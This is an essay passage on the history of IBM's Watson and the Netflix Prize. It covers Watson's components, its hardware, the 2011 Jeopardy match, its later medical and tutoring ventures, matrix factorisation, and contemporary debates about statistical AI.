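Brown and colleagues tested how much Watson's components mattered by removing them. Removing all 50 evidence scorers lowered the share of clues Watson answered correctly by 21.1 percentage points, to 50.0 per cent. Removing any single scorer lowered it by less than 1 point. They compare Watson to a suspension bridge that does not depend on any single cable.

A scorer could be useful even if removing it caused only a small loss, because other scorers could make up for much of its absence. Sixteen of the scorers checked whether a candidate was the right type of thing. Removing all 16 lost nearly 5 points, but restoring only the best one recovered about 3. Many scorers added between 2 and 5 points when IBM attached them to a much simpler version of the system. As with the Netflix blends, the first few good components produced much of the improvement, and later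 ones added less because they overlapped.

Watson got most of its answers from ordinary text, so it had to find and compare evidence that people had written for other purposes. Ferrucci and colleagues estimate that it could simply look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2 per cent of clues. Clues involve so many relations between things, worded in so many ways, that even reliably detecting the most common relations would have helped with only about a quarter of clues.

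By 2010 progress was slowing because the remaining problems were either very hard or so specialised that solving them would help with few clues. In an article for NASA's ASK Magazine, Ferrucci gives the example of a clue about a man who, after hearing that George Mallory's body had been found, said he still thought he was first. The answer is Edmund Hillary, but the clue never mentions Mount Everest, which connects the two men.

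The team tried to avoid "mole whacking", its term for writing special programs for rare cases. One clue about the novel Ivanhoe contained both "his" and "her", and Watson could not reliably tell which word the answer should replace. The researchers estimated how many clues had this problem, found very few, and left it unsolved. They made exceptions for some puzzles, which made up only 2 to 3 per cent of clues but usually filled a whole category. Getting all five clues in a category wrong could lose a game. Watson therefore combined a general system for finding answers in text with tools built for one quiz show.

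### What the hardware bought

At the end of 2008, DeepQA had already reached 70 per cent precision, but it needed about two hours to answer one question on a single processor. IBM then divided the work among about 2,500 cores, the processing units inside chips. Dividing two hours evenly by 2,500 gives about 2.9 seconds, close to the 3 to 5 seconds that Watson took. The work was easy to divide because a program could score one passage for one candidate answer without waiting for the rest.

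Dividing the time on one processor by the number of cores gives only a rough estimate of Watson's speed. Brown and colleagues say that the later system, running on one processor, took 20 to 30 minutes per question on average and nearly two hours only for the slowest questions. If 2,500 cores had shared 25 minutes of work perfectly, they would have finished in 0.6 seconds. But some stages had to wait for others. In *Making Watson fast*, Epstein, Schor and colleagues describe a typical case in which the slowest of the initial searches alone took 1.2 seconds.

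Better software also saved time. Epstein and colleagues kept all of Watson's data in memory, which is much faster to read than a disk. They analysed the grammar of the stored text in advance, a job that could take hundreds of processors many days. With these changes, Watson's average time fell below 3 seconds on 2,300 cores. For the televised match, IBM used 90 servers with 2,880 cores and 15 terabytes of memory, according to *Weighing Watson's Impact* in Communications of the ACM.

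The hardware used in the match therefore made Watson faster. One processor running the same programs would have reached the same answers, only much later. The accuracy came from the question-answering techniques, which IBM worked on for two years before it seriously tried to speed up the system, and which it kept improving as the match approached. But Watson could not have used that accuracy in the game without the hardware, because the host takes about three seconds to read a clue, and one processor could have examined only a tiny part of the evidence in that time.

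Computing power also helped to produce Watson's accuracy. Ferrucci and colleagues report more than 5,500 experiments in three years, averaging about 2,000 processor-hours each. That is 11 million hours, or more than 1,250 years on a single processor. The number of experiments later rose to more than 7,000 according to Brown and colleagues, or more than 8,000 according to Ferrucci (2010), in slides also titled *Building Watson*.

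Each experiment took a lot of computing because small improvements are hard to detect. A test on a few thousand clues could reliably detect a difference of about half a percentage point, but many new components added less than that to the full system. At 25 minutes per clue, one test on 3,500 clues takes almost 1,500 processor-hours. The researchers had to run these tests because a program that worked well alone might add nothing alongside 100 others. IBM built a separate cluster of several hundred servers for them. Ferrucci and colleagues write that without such computing power they could not have run the experiments, and would probably never have thought of many of them.

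Watson's method was very different from the search that Deep Blue relied on, since Watson compared only a few hundred possible answers to each clue. Building Watson, however, took a lot of engineering labour. About two dozen researchers worked for nearly four years, wrote more than 500,000 lines of code, and used 11 million hours of computation to decide which parts of that work to keep. The Netflix contestants had also tested and combined many methods, but they could do most of it on ordinary PCs.

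### The match and the buzzer

Before it appeared on television, Watson won 47 of 73 practice games against people who had mostly been on Jeopardy only once or twice. An improved version then won 39 of 55 against much stronger players, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of the show's Tournament of Champions. These games are better evidence of Watson's ability than the televised match, which was only two games. Watson lost almost 30 per cent of its practice games against the stronger players, so it could easily have lost on television.

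IBM recorded the match at its research laboratory on 14 January 2011. Markoff (2011) reports in *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'* that Watson and Brad Rutter were tied at $5,000 after the first episode, with Ken Jennings at $2,000. After the second episode, Watson had $35,734, Rutter $10,400 and Jennings $4,800. The final totals were $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

Watson's best-known mistake came at the end of the first game. The category was U.S. Cities, and contestants had to name the city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The answer is Chicago, but Watson, which had bet only $947, responded "What is Toronto?????" The question marks indicated very low confidence. Ferrucci explained that Watson had given the category title little weight because such titles are often a poor guide to the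 answer. Watson would probably not have buzzed in on an ordinary clue, but every contestant has to answer in the final round.

The main complaint about the match concerned the buzzer. Watson could not see or hear, so it received each clue as electronic text when the clue appeared on the board. Gondek (2010) explains in *How Watson “sees,” “hears,” and “speaks” to play Jeopardy!* that a member of the show's staff switched on a light when the host finished reading, to tell contestants that they could buzz. Anyone who pressed too early had to wait a fraction of a second before trying again. Watson received an electronic signal instead of the light. But the show required it to press a real button, and an IBM spokeswoman told the Associated Press (2011) that this was meant to make the game as fair as possible.

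When Watson was confident, it could press the button in as little as 10 milliseconds. It buzzed first on 24 of the 30 clues in one round. According to TIME's *10 Questions for IBM's Watson*, Jennings said that "the buzzer is all" for anyone trying to win the show, and that human reflexes could not match Watson's consistent timing. Aaronson thought a contest without buzzers would have been much closer and more interesting, because nobody needed another demonstration that computers react faster than people. He suggested delaying Watson's buzzer by a tenth of a second.

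According to a reader of Aaronson's blog, Ferrucci replied that people can hear the host and anticipate the end of the clue. A contestant with perfect timing can buzz the moment the light comes on, whereas Watson had to wait for the signal. Both human players said Watson's speed was not necessarily unfair, and Rutter pointed out that he had beaten it to the buzzer a couple of times. Another reader objected that anticipating the light is risky and rarely works.

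IBM's own estimates support the critics' view that Watson had a large advantage on the buzzer. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that Watson would buzz first about 70 per cent of the time when two players as good as Jennings and Rutter were also trying to buzz. If all three had been equally fast, the figure would have been 33 per cent.

The buzzer mattered more because Watson was probably no better than its opponents at answering the clues. Tesauro and colleagues estimated from the records of the ten most successful players that such players try to answer 85.5 per cent of clues and get 91.5 per cent of those right. They would therefore answer about 78 per cent of all clues correctly, compared with Watson's 71.1 per cent in IBM's test. The comparison is rough, because the human figure comes from a model of past games and the two sets of clues were different, but it suggests that Watson might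 have lost a contest without buzzers. Watson's speed could win the match by a large margin only because IBM had already brought its accuracy close to that of the best human players.

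## Did either system work on anything else?

If Watson was only a machine for winning Jeopardy, it should have done badly at any other task until someone rebuilt it. IBM ran a small test of this more than two years before the match, and after the match it spent a decade trying to sell Watson for much harder work.

### A second set of questions

In mid-2008 IBM and Carnegie Mellon University tried DeepQA on questions from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation where IBM's older system, PIQUANT, had done well. TREC questions ask for facts, as most Jeopardy clues do, but in much simpler wording. DeepQA was by then answering more than half of all Jeopardy clues correctly. Without any changes, it answered only about 35 per cent of the TREC questions correctly, according to Ferrucci and colleagues.

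The researchers then adapted DeepQA in two ways. They added parts of PIQUANT and of OpenEphyra, a system from Carnegie Mellon, that worked out what type of answer a question called for and found answers of that type in text. The two systems classified answers differently, but DeepQA could use both without anyone reconciling them, and the work took a few weeks. The researchers also used TREC questions to retrain the model that ranks answers, so that the weight given to each score suited the new task. Accuracy rose to over 60 per cent. PIQUANT and OpenEphyra had both scored below 50 per cent on TREC, even though their makers had designed them for it.

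When the team repeated the experiment in 2010, DeepQA scored 51 per cent before adaptation and 67 per cent after. This time, the new ranking model also drew on a ranking model trained on Jeopardy clues.

The scores before adaptation are the better evidence of generality. They rose by about 16 points during two years in which IBM was working on Jeopardy, so a good part of that work must have applied beyond the quiz. The adapted scores are harder to interpret because DeepQA by then contained parts of the systems it was beating. Ferrucci and colleagues don't report how much of the gain came from those parts rather than from retraining.

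TREC was also similar to Jeopardy but easier. PIQUANT and OpenEphyra both did far worse on Jeopardy clues than on TREC questions. The experiment shows that DeepQA could quickly incorporate tools from a related task and do well at it. It gives little evidence of how DeepQA would do on tasks where the answer isn't a short fact already written down somewhere.

### What a new field required

After the match, IBM wanted to use Watson in medicine and other professions. *AdaptWatson* (Ferrucci and Brown, 2012) describes how to adapt it to a new field. Engineers run the system on questions from that field, and experts check the answers. Researchers then sort the mistakes into classes and estimate how much accuracy would rise if they solved each class completely. They drop the classes that would raise accuracy too little. They invent and test new algorithms for the rest, then repeat the process.

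Ferrucci and Brown called the research the most expensive part of the process. They hoped less of it would be needed as IBM built up a stock of reusable algorithms, but acknowledged that a new field "requires inventing new technologies". Retraining the weights was routine by comparison. DeepQA's way of organising the work was general, but the finished product was much less so.

In *WatsonPaths*, Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017) tested a version of Watson adapted to medicine on 500 multiple-choice medical exam questions it had not seen, most with five or six possible answers. They compared it with a simple search program and with WatsonPaths, a new system that used Watson as a component.

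| System | All 500 questions | 156 diagnosis questions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple search | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| Watson, adapted to medicine | 42.0% | 53.8% |
| WatsonPaths | 48.0% | 64.1% |

Guessing would have scored 19.8 per cent on the full set. Watson's method therefore worked to some extent on these questions, but it still got most of them wrong.

The main reason is that the evidence for a Jeopardy answer is usually in one document, while a patient's case needs evidence from several. One question describes a 32-year-old woman with diabetes, failing kidneys, low haemoglobin and normal-looking red blood cells. One passage says that low haemoglobin indicates anaemia, another that the kidneys produce the hormone erythropoietin, and a third that a lack of this hormone causes her type of anaemia. No passage describes this particular woman, so Watson's scorers had nothing to match her whole story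 against. Long case histories also contain irrelevant details, which lower the right answer's score.

WatsonPaths broke the case into findings and asked Watson a short question about each, such as what type 1 diabetes causes. It combined the answers into a graph that linked findings to possible causes, then calculated how strongly the whole graph supported each choice. This added 6 points on the full set and about 10 on diagnosis. Lally and colleagues kept the graph free of medical assumptions so that it could also be used in fields such as car repair. But IBM had to invent the extra reasoning, as Ferrucci and Brown had predicted.

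### Two cancer projects

IBM's best-known medical failure was at the MD Anderson Cancer Center. In June 2012, the center signed a contract for a system that would read patients' records and the medical literature and advise doctors on treatment. The University of Texas later audited the project. CIO reports that MD Anderson spent $62 million, almost $40 million of it on IBM, and extended the contract 12 times. In September 2016, the system was still not in clinical use.

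Much of this had nothing to do with answering questions. The project started with one form of leukaemia, took on five more after eight months, and added lung cancer two years later. In 2016 the hospital changed its medical records system, and nobody updated the adviser to read the new one. The auditors looked only at contracts and purchasing, and warned readers not to treat their report as a judgement of the technology. IBM called the pilot "a success" that could probably have gone further, according to *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* in Becker's Hospital Review.

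In *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the medical news site STAT that Scientific American republished, project leader Lynda Chin described more technical obstacles. Her team spent many hours trying to get Watson to read doctors' notes, with their abbreviations, mistakes and personal shorthand. This looks like a failure of the method, since Watson was developed on encyclopaedias and news articles, which are written for strangers. Chin's team also had too little data. She said even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to work out which kinds of patient respond to which treatment, a shortage that would have hampered any system that learns from cases.

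Watson for Oncology, a separate product that IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, did reach hospitals, and more than 50 had agreements to use it by 2017. But STAT found that its recommendations came entirely from Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors, who specified how to treat patients with particular characteristics. The system searched the literature for studies to show alongside its recommendations, but those studies did not determine them. It also did not learn from whether earlier patients had lived or died.

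STAT's reporters watched five IBM engineers and three oncologists train Watson on bladder cancer. For each hypothetical patient, the doctors decided which treatments Watson should recommend, offer as alternatives or advise against, sometimes with hardly any evidence. In nearly six years, this kind of work had covered seven types of cancer. It is a clear example of engineering built up case by case, but it is poor evidence about DeepQA, because Watson had chosen its Jeopardy answers in a very different way.

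Most evaluations measured how often the product agreed with local doctors. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, reviewed 26 such studies and found agreement ranging from 23.2 to 95.83 per cent. Agreement tended to be lower for older patients, for advanced cancers, and where the recommended treatments were hard to get. In South Korea, for instance, the national insurance system did not cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. These disagreements arose mostly because the product reflected one American hospital's preferences, so they don't show that it misinterpreted the patients' cases.

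Agreement with doctors is a weak measure, because good doctors disagree and a system that copies them can't improve on them. Still, the same review covers eight studies of much simpler programs that encode treatment guidelines as decision trees. In seven of those studies, agreement was between 81 and 99 per cent. The patients and the scoring differed, so the results aren't directly comparable with Watson's, but they give no sign that Watson's sophistication helped.

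Some complaints did concern how the system handled evidence. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean surgeon, said that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. He normally used taxanes only after the cancer had spread there, and the study Watson showed him in support was of patients whose cancer had spread. Mark Kris, Memorial Sloan Kettering's lead trainer, said in remarks quoted by BigDATAwire (2021) that the information that leads a doctor to change a treatment may not be the main point of the paper it comes from. A program that looks for statistical associations can easily miss that information.

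IBM replied that the product saved doctors time and was improving quickly, and that specialists had validated it before hospitals used it. Some customers were satisfied with it. At a hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists, doctors followed its suggestions almost every time, and their patients probably got better advice than before. But IBM ran no clinical trial. Its sales staff also claimed that Watson could find "even new approaches" to cancer care. That was a failure of salesmanship, because a system trained to repeat one hospital's preferences could not find new approaches, even with a better algorithm.

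### The tutor and the sale

IBM also spent more than $100 million trying to make Watson a tutor. In *A Cautionary AI tale*, Toppo (2024) reports that 130 technologists worked on the project, with the publisher Pearson and the makers of Sesame Street as partners. The project had essentially ended by 2017.

Kristen DiCerbo, who worked on the project at Pearson, said that about 20 of her colleagues trained Watson on thousands of students' answers to textbook questions. It looked promising for the first few exchanges, but when a student said something it didn't expect, it had no answer or gave one that made no sense. Watson therefore failed something close to a direct test of generalisation.

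Satya Nitta, who led the work at IBM, concluded instead that the tutor failed because software can't keep children engaged as a person can. Many students typed "IDK", for "I don't know", or wrote shorter and shorter replies, and the tutor had little or no visible effect on what they learned. If he is right, a far better question-answering system might have failed too. IBM declined to comment.

In January 2022 the investment firm Francisco Partners (2022) announced that it would buy much of IBM's Watson Health business, including imaging software and large collections of medical data. Ridley (2022), in *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*, gives the reported price as more than $1 billion and notes that the deal left out the core Watson technology. IBM had paid $2.6 billion for just one of the companies it bought to build up its health business. IBM said it remained committed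 to Watson and wanted to concentrate on cloud computing and AI that could serve many industries.

### What Netflix kept

The Netflix Prize work was put to more modest use than Watson, but with more success. Netflix put a matrix factorisation model and a restricted Boltzmann machine into service, both from the entry that won the 2007 progress prize. The company reported in April 2012 that the two had errors (RMSE) of 0.8914 and 0.8990 on their own, and that a simple blend of them had an error of 0.88. The blend improved on Cinematch by about 7.5 per cent, roughly three quarters of the improvement the final winners achieved. Netflix's engineers still had to rework both algorithms to handle 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and to handle new ones as customers added them.

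Netflix also tested parts of the final blend. FlowingData quotes its conclusion that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort" of putting it into service. Netflix was weighing the work of running hundreds of models against a gain of two or three points in accuracy.

By then Netflix also cared less about predicting star ratings. When it mailed DVDs, a rating was often the only sign that a customer had watched the film. With streaming, it could see what people played, when they stopped, and which suggestions they ignored. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) estimate in *The Netflix Recommender System* that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of looking, having considered 10 to 20 titles. Netflix now had to show each member something they would play within the first screen or two of suggestions.

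A predicted rating is a poor guide to that. People may give a worthy documentary five stars and still never feel like watching one on a weekday evening. Amatriain and Basilico (2012), in *Netflix Recommendations*, therefore start from a score that combines two things:

score = (w₁ × popularity) + (w₂ × predicted rating)

If w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 1, a documentary with a popularity of 0.1 and a predicted rating of 4.6 scores 4.8. A thriller with a popularity of 0.9 and a predicted rating of 3.9 scores 5.7, so it ranks higher. The Netflix Prize had rewarded accuracy only in the predicted rating.

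By 2015 Netflix used several ranking programs. One ordered the catalogue within each genre, another chose the top picks, and others handled current trends or shows that members hadn't finished. Each needed its own data and training. The predicted star rating had become one of several facts Netflix might display beside a title, and in 2017 the company replaced stars with a thumbs up or down. Even so, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say that algorithms from the contest were still predicting ratings in 2015, and they name matrix factorisation as one of the techniques behind the newer programs.

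### Matrix factorisation outside film

Since around 1990, well before the Netflix Prize, researchers had been using matrix factorisation on tables of words and documents to find texts on the same subject, even when the texts used different words. The contest made the technique famous, and its entrants showed how to train it on a table that is almost entirely empty.

One later use is a long way from recommending films. On the social network X, volunteers write Community Notes to correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. X's published description of its method credits the Netflix contestant Simon Funk with making the approach famous. In its basic form it predicts

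rating = average + rater's adjustment + note's adjustment + (rater's factor × note's factor),

which is Koren's equation with notes in place of films. The factor tends to line up with political views. If only one side likes a note, the product of the factors explains its good ratings, and the note's own adjustment stays low. If people on both sides like it, the product can't explain that, so the adjustment has to rise. X uses this adjustment to decide which notes to show. Netflix wanted to know each person's taste, whereas X estimates it in order to remove it.

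Matrix factorisation can therefore fairly be called a general principle, at least for problems in which many people judge many things. People have to choose what the rows and columns stand for, but they don't have to redesign the method. None of Watson's individual scorers has been used as widely.

### What does these jobs now

Large language models now answer quiz questions with almost none of Watson's special machinery. In 2020 OpenAI tested GPT-3 on TriviaQA, a collection of questions written by trivia enthusiasts. Given sample questions and answers in its prompt but no search engine, it got 71.2 per cent right. Watson had scored 71.1 per cent on Jeopardy clues, though these are more convoluted and the match is a coincidence. OpenAI had not built GPT-3 to play quizzes, and it had nothing like Watson's separate scorers and puzzle tools.

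Search is the part of Watson's design that has lasted best. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions that OpenAI collected by looking for ones that language models get wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered about 38 per cent of them correctly from memory, and a version that could search the web got 90 per cent in March 2025. Models have also improved at answering from memory. In November 2025 Google reported 72 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, without search, on a corrected version of the set. When a model like these does search, the same network reads the results and writes the answer, so nobody has to write one program to compare dates and another to compare grammar.

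The same models took over tasks on which Watson had struggled. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft found that GPT-4, with no special training in medicine, beat the passing score on practice material for the US medical licensing exam by more than 20 points. WatsonPaths had scored 48 per cent on a different set of similar questions. It is harder to assess how well language models choose cancer treatments. Wu and colleagues found 15 studies, but each covered only 10 to 171 patients, and the models they tested are now well out of date.

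Language models have fixed one of Watson's two problems as a tutor. DiCerbo, by then at the online school Khan Academy, tried an early version of GPT-4 in 2022 and saw at once that it could hold open conversations, which Watson could not. Toppo describes a student who asked ChatGPT about the green light in The Great Gatsby and ended up answering a question about her own hopes and dreams. Nitta accepted that such programs could help with homework, but in 2024 he still saw little evidence that students would use one long enough to master a subject.

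Netflix has moved in the same direction, though not as far. In March 2025 its engineers Ko-Jen Hsiao, Yesu Feng and Sudarshan Lamkhede published *Foundation Model for Personalized Recommendation*. They wrote that the company's many specialised models had become expensive to maintain, and that an improvement to one was hard to transfer to the others. Their solution was a single large model that learns from members' whole viewing histories, which contain hundreds of billions of actions. It treats each action roughly as a language model treats a word, and learns to predict the next one. Other programs at Netflix can use its predictions or its internal descriptions of members and titles, and engineers can train it further for a particular job.

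This model still needs a lot of design specific to Netflix. The engineers had to decide which actions to merge into a single unit, and how to make a long viewing count for more than a few minutes of a trailer. New titles have no viewing history, so the model also uses descriptions such as genre and storyline. It can support many parts of Netflix's service, but it can't take on an unrelated task described in a prompt, as GPT-3 can.

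## What did researchers conclude at the time?

Researchers began judging Watson before its match had finished, and before IBM had published a full account of the final system. Much of what they said repeated arguments that linguists and computer scientists had been having for years about whether a program that predicts well explains anything, and whether enough data can make up for a lack of theory.

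### Did IBM discover anything?

Henry Lieberman's standard was that a win must come from new general principles, and nobody could tell from the broadcast whether Watson met it. He admitted in MIT Technology Review that scientists wouldn't know who had really won until IBM published the details. In *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2*, Lieberman (2011) suggested that viewers meanwhile type the clues into Google and compare. The answer would often be somewhere on the resulting pages, but he considered picking it out "no mean feat".

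The blogger at The New Atlantis used the same comparison to belittle Watson, citing figures from the software designer Stephen Wolfram on how often a search for a clue turns up the answer. A reader objected that finding a page with the answer on it is much easier than giving the answer. Although the comparison favored Google, the reader said, Watson missed about a third fewer clues and could usually detect when it didn't have the answer. The blogger still maintained that IBM had only applied existing methods to a new subject.

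Watson's parts were old. *The Brains Behind Watson* (Hardesty, 2011) traces several of its strategies to Boris Katz of MIT, who began work on a question-answering system in the early 1980s. If Watson contained a new general principle, it was DeepQA's way of combining these parts, and the TREC experiment gives that idea only modest support.

Lieberman also believed that contests had harmed science by encouraging secrecy and small gains in specialised areas. He said that contests run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, had set AI back by years, but he gave no evidence. The Netflix Prize only partly fits his description. Contestants did spend years on tiny gains, but rivals joined forces, and the winners published their methods in detail.

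Ben Goertzel, a researcher in artificial general intelligence, was more generous. In *Watson*, Goertzel (2011) put the machine much closer to a search engine than to a "robot overlord", but felt some pride in it. He argued that Watson simply matched the text of a question against masses of possible answer text, whereas human intelligence combines language with abstraction, visual imagination, learned habits and new ideas. His description leaves out Watson's programs for comparing dates, places and logical structure, but he was right about the main limit, since Watson could rarely answer a question unless somebody had already written the answer down.

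Goertzel was "wholly confident" that within ten years Watson's descendants would play without stupid mistakes, and he expected its technology to contribute to human-level AI. But the language models that overtook Watson share little of its design except search, and they still make mistakes. His other forecast, that Watson would not start taking people's jobs right after the show, held up well.

### Prediction without explanation

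The linguist Noam Chomsky was the harshest of the well-known critics. In an interview that appears in Make's *IBM's Watson vs Humans, Noam Chomsky, Stephen Wolfram* (2011), he called Watson "a bigger steamroller" and said that it "understands nothing". He didn't explain the comparison, but presumably he meant that Watson's success teaches us no more about intelligence than a steamroller's strength teaches us about muscles.

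Chomsky argued his case more fully later that year at a symposium for MIT's 150th birthday, when the psychologist Steven Pinker asked him about the success of statistical models of language. He replied that the people who build them use a notion of success that is new in the history of science, one that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". He had long compared such work to collecting butterflies, which he considered harmless but not research, because research looks for explanatory principles.

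Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, answered Chomsky in an essay, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. One of Chomsky's arguments, from 1957, was about the limits of statistical models. The simplest kind, a Markov chain, predicts each word from a fixed number of words before it. In "She never, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment", the verb has to agree with "She". If the speaker repeats "ever" more times than the model looks back, the model cannot choose between "fiddles" and "fiddle". Norvig accepted the argument but pointed out that it rules out only Markov chains. Other statistical models represent a sentence as a tree of phrases and attach probabilities to the tree.

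Chomsky's most famous example was "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The sentence is grammatical, but the same words in reverse order are not. Nobody had written either before, so he concluded that statistics about past sentences could not distinguish them. In 2001 Fernando Pereira tested the two versions with a model that sorts words into categories and was trained on newspaper text. It gave the grammatical version a probability 200,000 times higher. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model trained on books from 1800 to 1954, before Chomsky published the sentence, and the ratio was still about 10,000. Both models can do this because they assign a small probability to word combinations that did not appear in their training text.

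So statistical models can do more than Chomsky had allowed, but that doesn't answer his complaint that they explain nothing. Norvig checked the spelling rule "I before E except after C" against a trillion words of English. He found that always choosing IE over EI would be right 79 per cent of the time. Adding the exception for C lowers this to 75 per cent, because words like "science" and "society" are more common than words like "receive". A long table of letter sequences could be far more accurate than the rule, but Norvig conceded that it would give no concise insight into how spelling works.

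Another of his examples shows what an explanation is worth. When n justices of the US Supreme Court all shake hands with each other, the number of handshakes is

h = n × (n − 1) / 2.

A table could list the formula's answers for every n from 0 to 9. Since the court has nine justices, Norvig says the table and the formula are the same theory. But if Congress added a tenth justice, the formula would give 45, while the table would have no entry. Whether a system has learned something like the formula or something like the table therefore matters in practice to anyone who wants it to work beyond its training data.

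Norvig traced the disagreement to a division that the statistician Leo Breiman had described in 2001. Breiman estimated that 98 per cent of statisticians assumed a fairly simple process had produced their data and tried to identify it. The rest used whatever complicated method best predicted new data, without assuming that nature worked the same way. Breiman sided with the minority because he thought that if the simple model was wrong, the majority's conclusions described the model rather than the world.

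Chomsky and Norvig were partly talking about different things. Chomsky wanted a theory of the human capacity for language, and he may be right that a machine like Watson contributes nothing to one. Even if he is, it doesn't follow that machines built from statistics must remain limited. His remarks about Watson included no prediction that later events could confirm or refute. Norvig claimed only that engineering success is evidence, though not proof, of a good scientific model.

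### How far could data replace theory?

Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft measured the effect of more data ten years before Watson's match. They wanted a better grammar checker and had to decide whether to work on new algorithms or gather more text. They tested a program on choosing between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than", by hiding the word and having the program guess it. Nobody had to label the training examples by hand, because any well-edited text already contains the right word.

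Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, trained four learning methods on up to a billion words, a thousand times more than earlier studies had used. They tested them on a million words from the Wall Street Journal, which was not among the training texts. Averaged over ten sets of words, accuracy followed roughly

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(number of training words),

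where a and b differ between methods. Each tenfold increase in text therefore added about the same number of percentage points, and the gains had not levelled off at a billion words. For "then" and "than", accuracy rose from 96.2 per cent with a million words to 98.8 per cent with a billion. For "among" and "between", it rose from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent. A thousand times more text thus removed about two thirds of the errors in one case and not quite half in the other.

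The choice of method mattered less than the amount of text. A companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, reports that the worst method given about 20 million words beat the best method given 1 million. One very simple program used only the words on either side of the gap and recorded what had usually appeared between them. It was among the best with a million words and the worst with a billion. Researchers who had compared methods on the usual small collections of text could easily have chosen the wrong one to develop.

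Combining methods also became less useful as the amount of text grew. A vote among three of them helped when there was little text, added almost nothing beyond a million words, and reduced accuracy on the largest collections. The methods increasingly made the same mistakes. With a million words, when one of two methods was wrong, the other was right 26 per cent of the time, but with a billion words this fell to 16 per cent. Combining methods may therefore help partly by making up for a lack of data, although it also helped the Netflix contestants, who had 100 million ratings.

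Banko and Brill also examined a sample of the errors that one method made after training on a billion words. In 57 per cent of them, the sentence contained a helpful word that was missing from the training text, so more text might have fixed the error. In 42 per cent, the clues that the program used were not enough to determine the answer, and more text would not have helped without a better method, even though the task was well suited to learning from large amounts of data.

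In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Halevy, Norvig and Pereira told researchers to stop trying to write elegant theories of language and to use very large collections of text. Simple models with a lot of data, they wrote, invariably beat elaborate models with less. One of their examples was a program that fills a gap in a photograph with pieces of other photographs. The same algorithm did badly with thousands of pictures to choose from and quite well with millions.

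"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" argued that people make only a finite number of distinctions, so for many tasks a billion or so examples give a program something close to a complete list of what it needs. Memorising that list then works better than looking for general rules. Speech recognition and translation are not especially easy, but the paper argued that they had advanced fastest because people do both every day and leave records that a program can learn from.

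Like the handshake table, this approach works only for cases that somebody has already recorded. The web plausibly covers everyday phrases, but a patient can have a combination of symptoms that nobody has described, and Watson struggled with such cases. Halevy and his colleagues wrote that a trillion-word collection could support a complete model of some tasks "if only we knew how to extract the model from the data", so they did not claim that data was sufficient by itself.

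"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" gave advice that has a mixed record. It urged researchers to learn from ordinary text that nobody had labelled by hand, as large language models now do. It also warned against abstract representations that have no counterpart in words, because these are hard to check and tend to lose information. That warning was a poor guide even in 2009, when the leading Netflix teams relied on learned factors that often had no meaning anyone could name. Language models also depend on such representations.

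Hayes found the success of these "shallow" methods both exciting and perplexing. One reason he suggested is that a large collection of text already contains the information in grammars and dictionaries, since the people who write those books get it from texts. But the methods "weren't supposed to work", he wrote, and researchers now had to explain why they did. Chomsky's demand for explanatory principles could then apply to the machines as well as to human language.

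### Brittleness and common sense

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near", a reply to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicted that machines would far surpass human intelligence by about 2045. Allen and Greaves thought existing AI was brittle, meaning that it failed on problems outside its narrow speciality. They said, for example, that it could not work out that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance.

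Lieberman had noticed a similar gap in Watson. The correct response to one clue was the anatomical oddity of the gymnast George Eyser, who was missing a leg, but Watson answered "leg". Lieberman thought this was more than a simple bug, because recognising an oddity requires knowing what is normal, and people often write things down because they are unusual. A program that finds a statement in a text can't tell whether the writer included it as a typical fact or a surprising one. If this is right, more text of the same kind might not supply common sense.

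AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen and Greaves' larger argument that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. The software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from copying a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected all three to be slow. They described a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding the brain reveals further complications, and thought it would also slow AI research.

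Only the first route strictly requires a science of cognition, so the argument depends on the other two also being slow. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning technology lets people simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves had an answer to that, because a scan doesn't show how the parts behave. Their case against building AI from scratch was weaker. They argued that progress had been slow and had far to go, but as AI Impacts points out, this can't establish that AI will miss a particular date. That would require some measure of the speed and the remaining distance, and they offered neither.

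Kurzweil replied that Watson had obtained its knowledge by reading, without anyone having to write it in by hand. Halevy and his colleagues mention a project that encoded a chemistry textbook by hand for $10,000 a page. At that price, encoding Watson's 200 million pages by hand would have cost $2 trillion.

But IBM's researchers still had to write the programs that used the text. In a later interview that Slashdot quotes, Kurzweil called Watson "a pretty weak reader on each page" that made up for it by reading so many, and said it didn't understand the implications of what it read. At Google, he planned to have a computer read tens of billions of pages.

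A reply on the online forum LessWrong, *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, accepted that AI was brittle. Its writer suspected that strong AI would probably not be far off by the time a machine could make the inference about the tightrope walker. Both sides saw this kind of common sense as a late and difficult step. Language models now make such inferences easily, and their builders did not first need a detailed science of the brain. The tightrope walker is no longer a good test, since the article may be in a model's training data. Allen and Greaves could still be right about 2045, but they underestimated what people could build from scratch without understanding how minds work.

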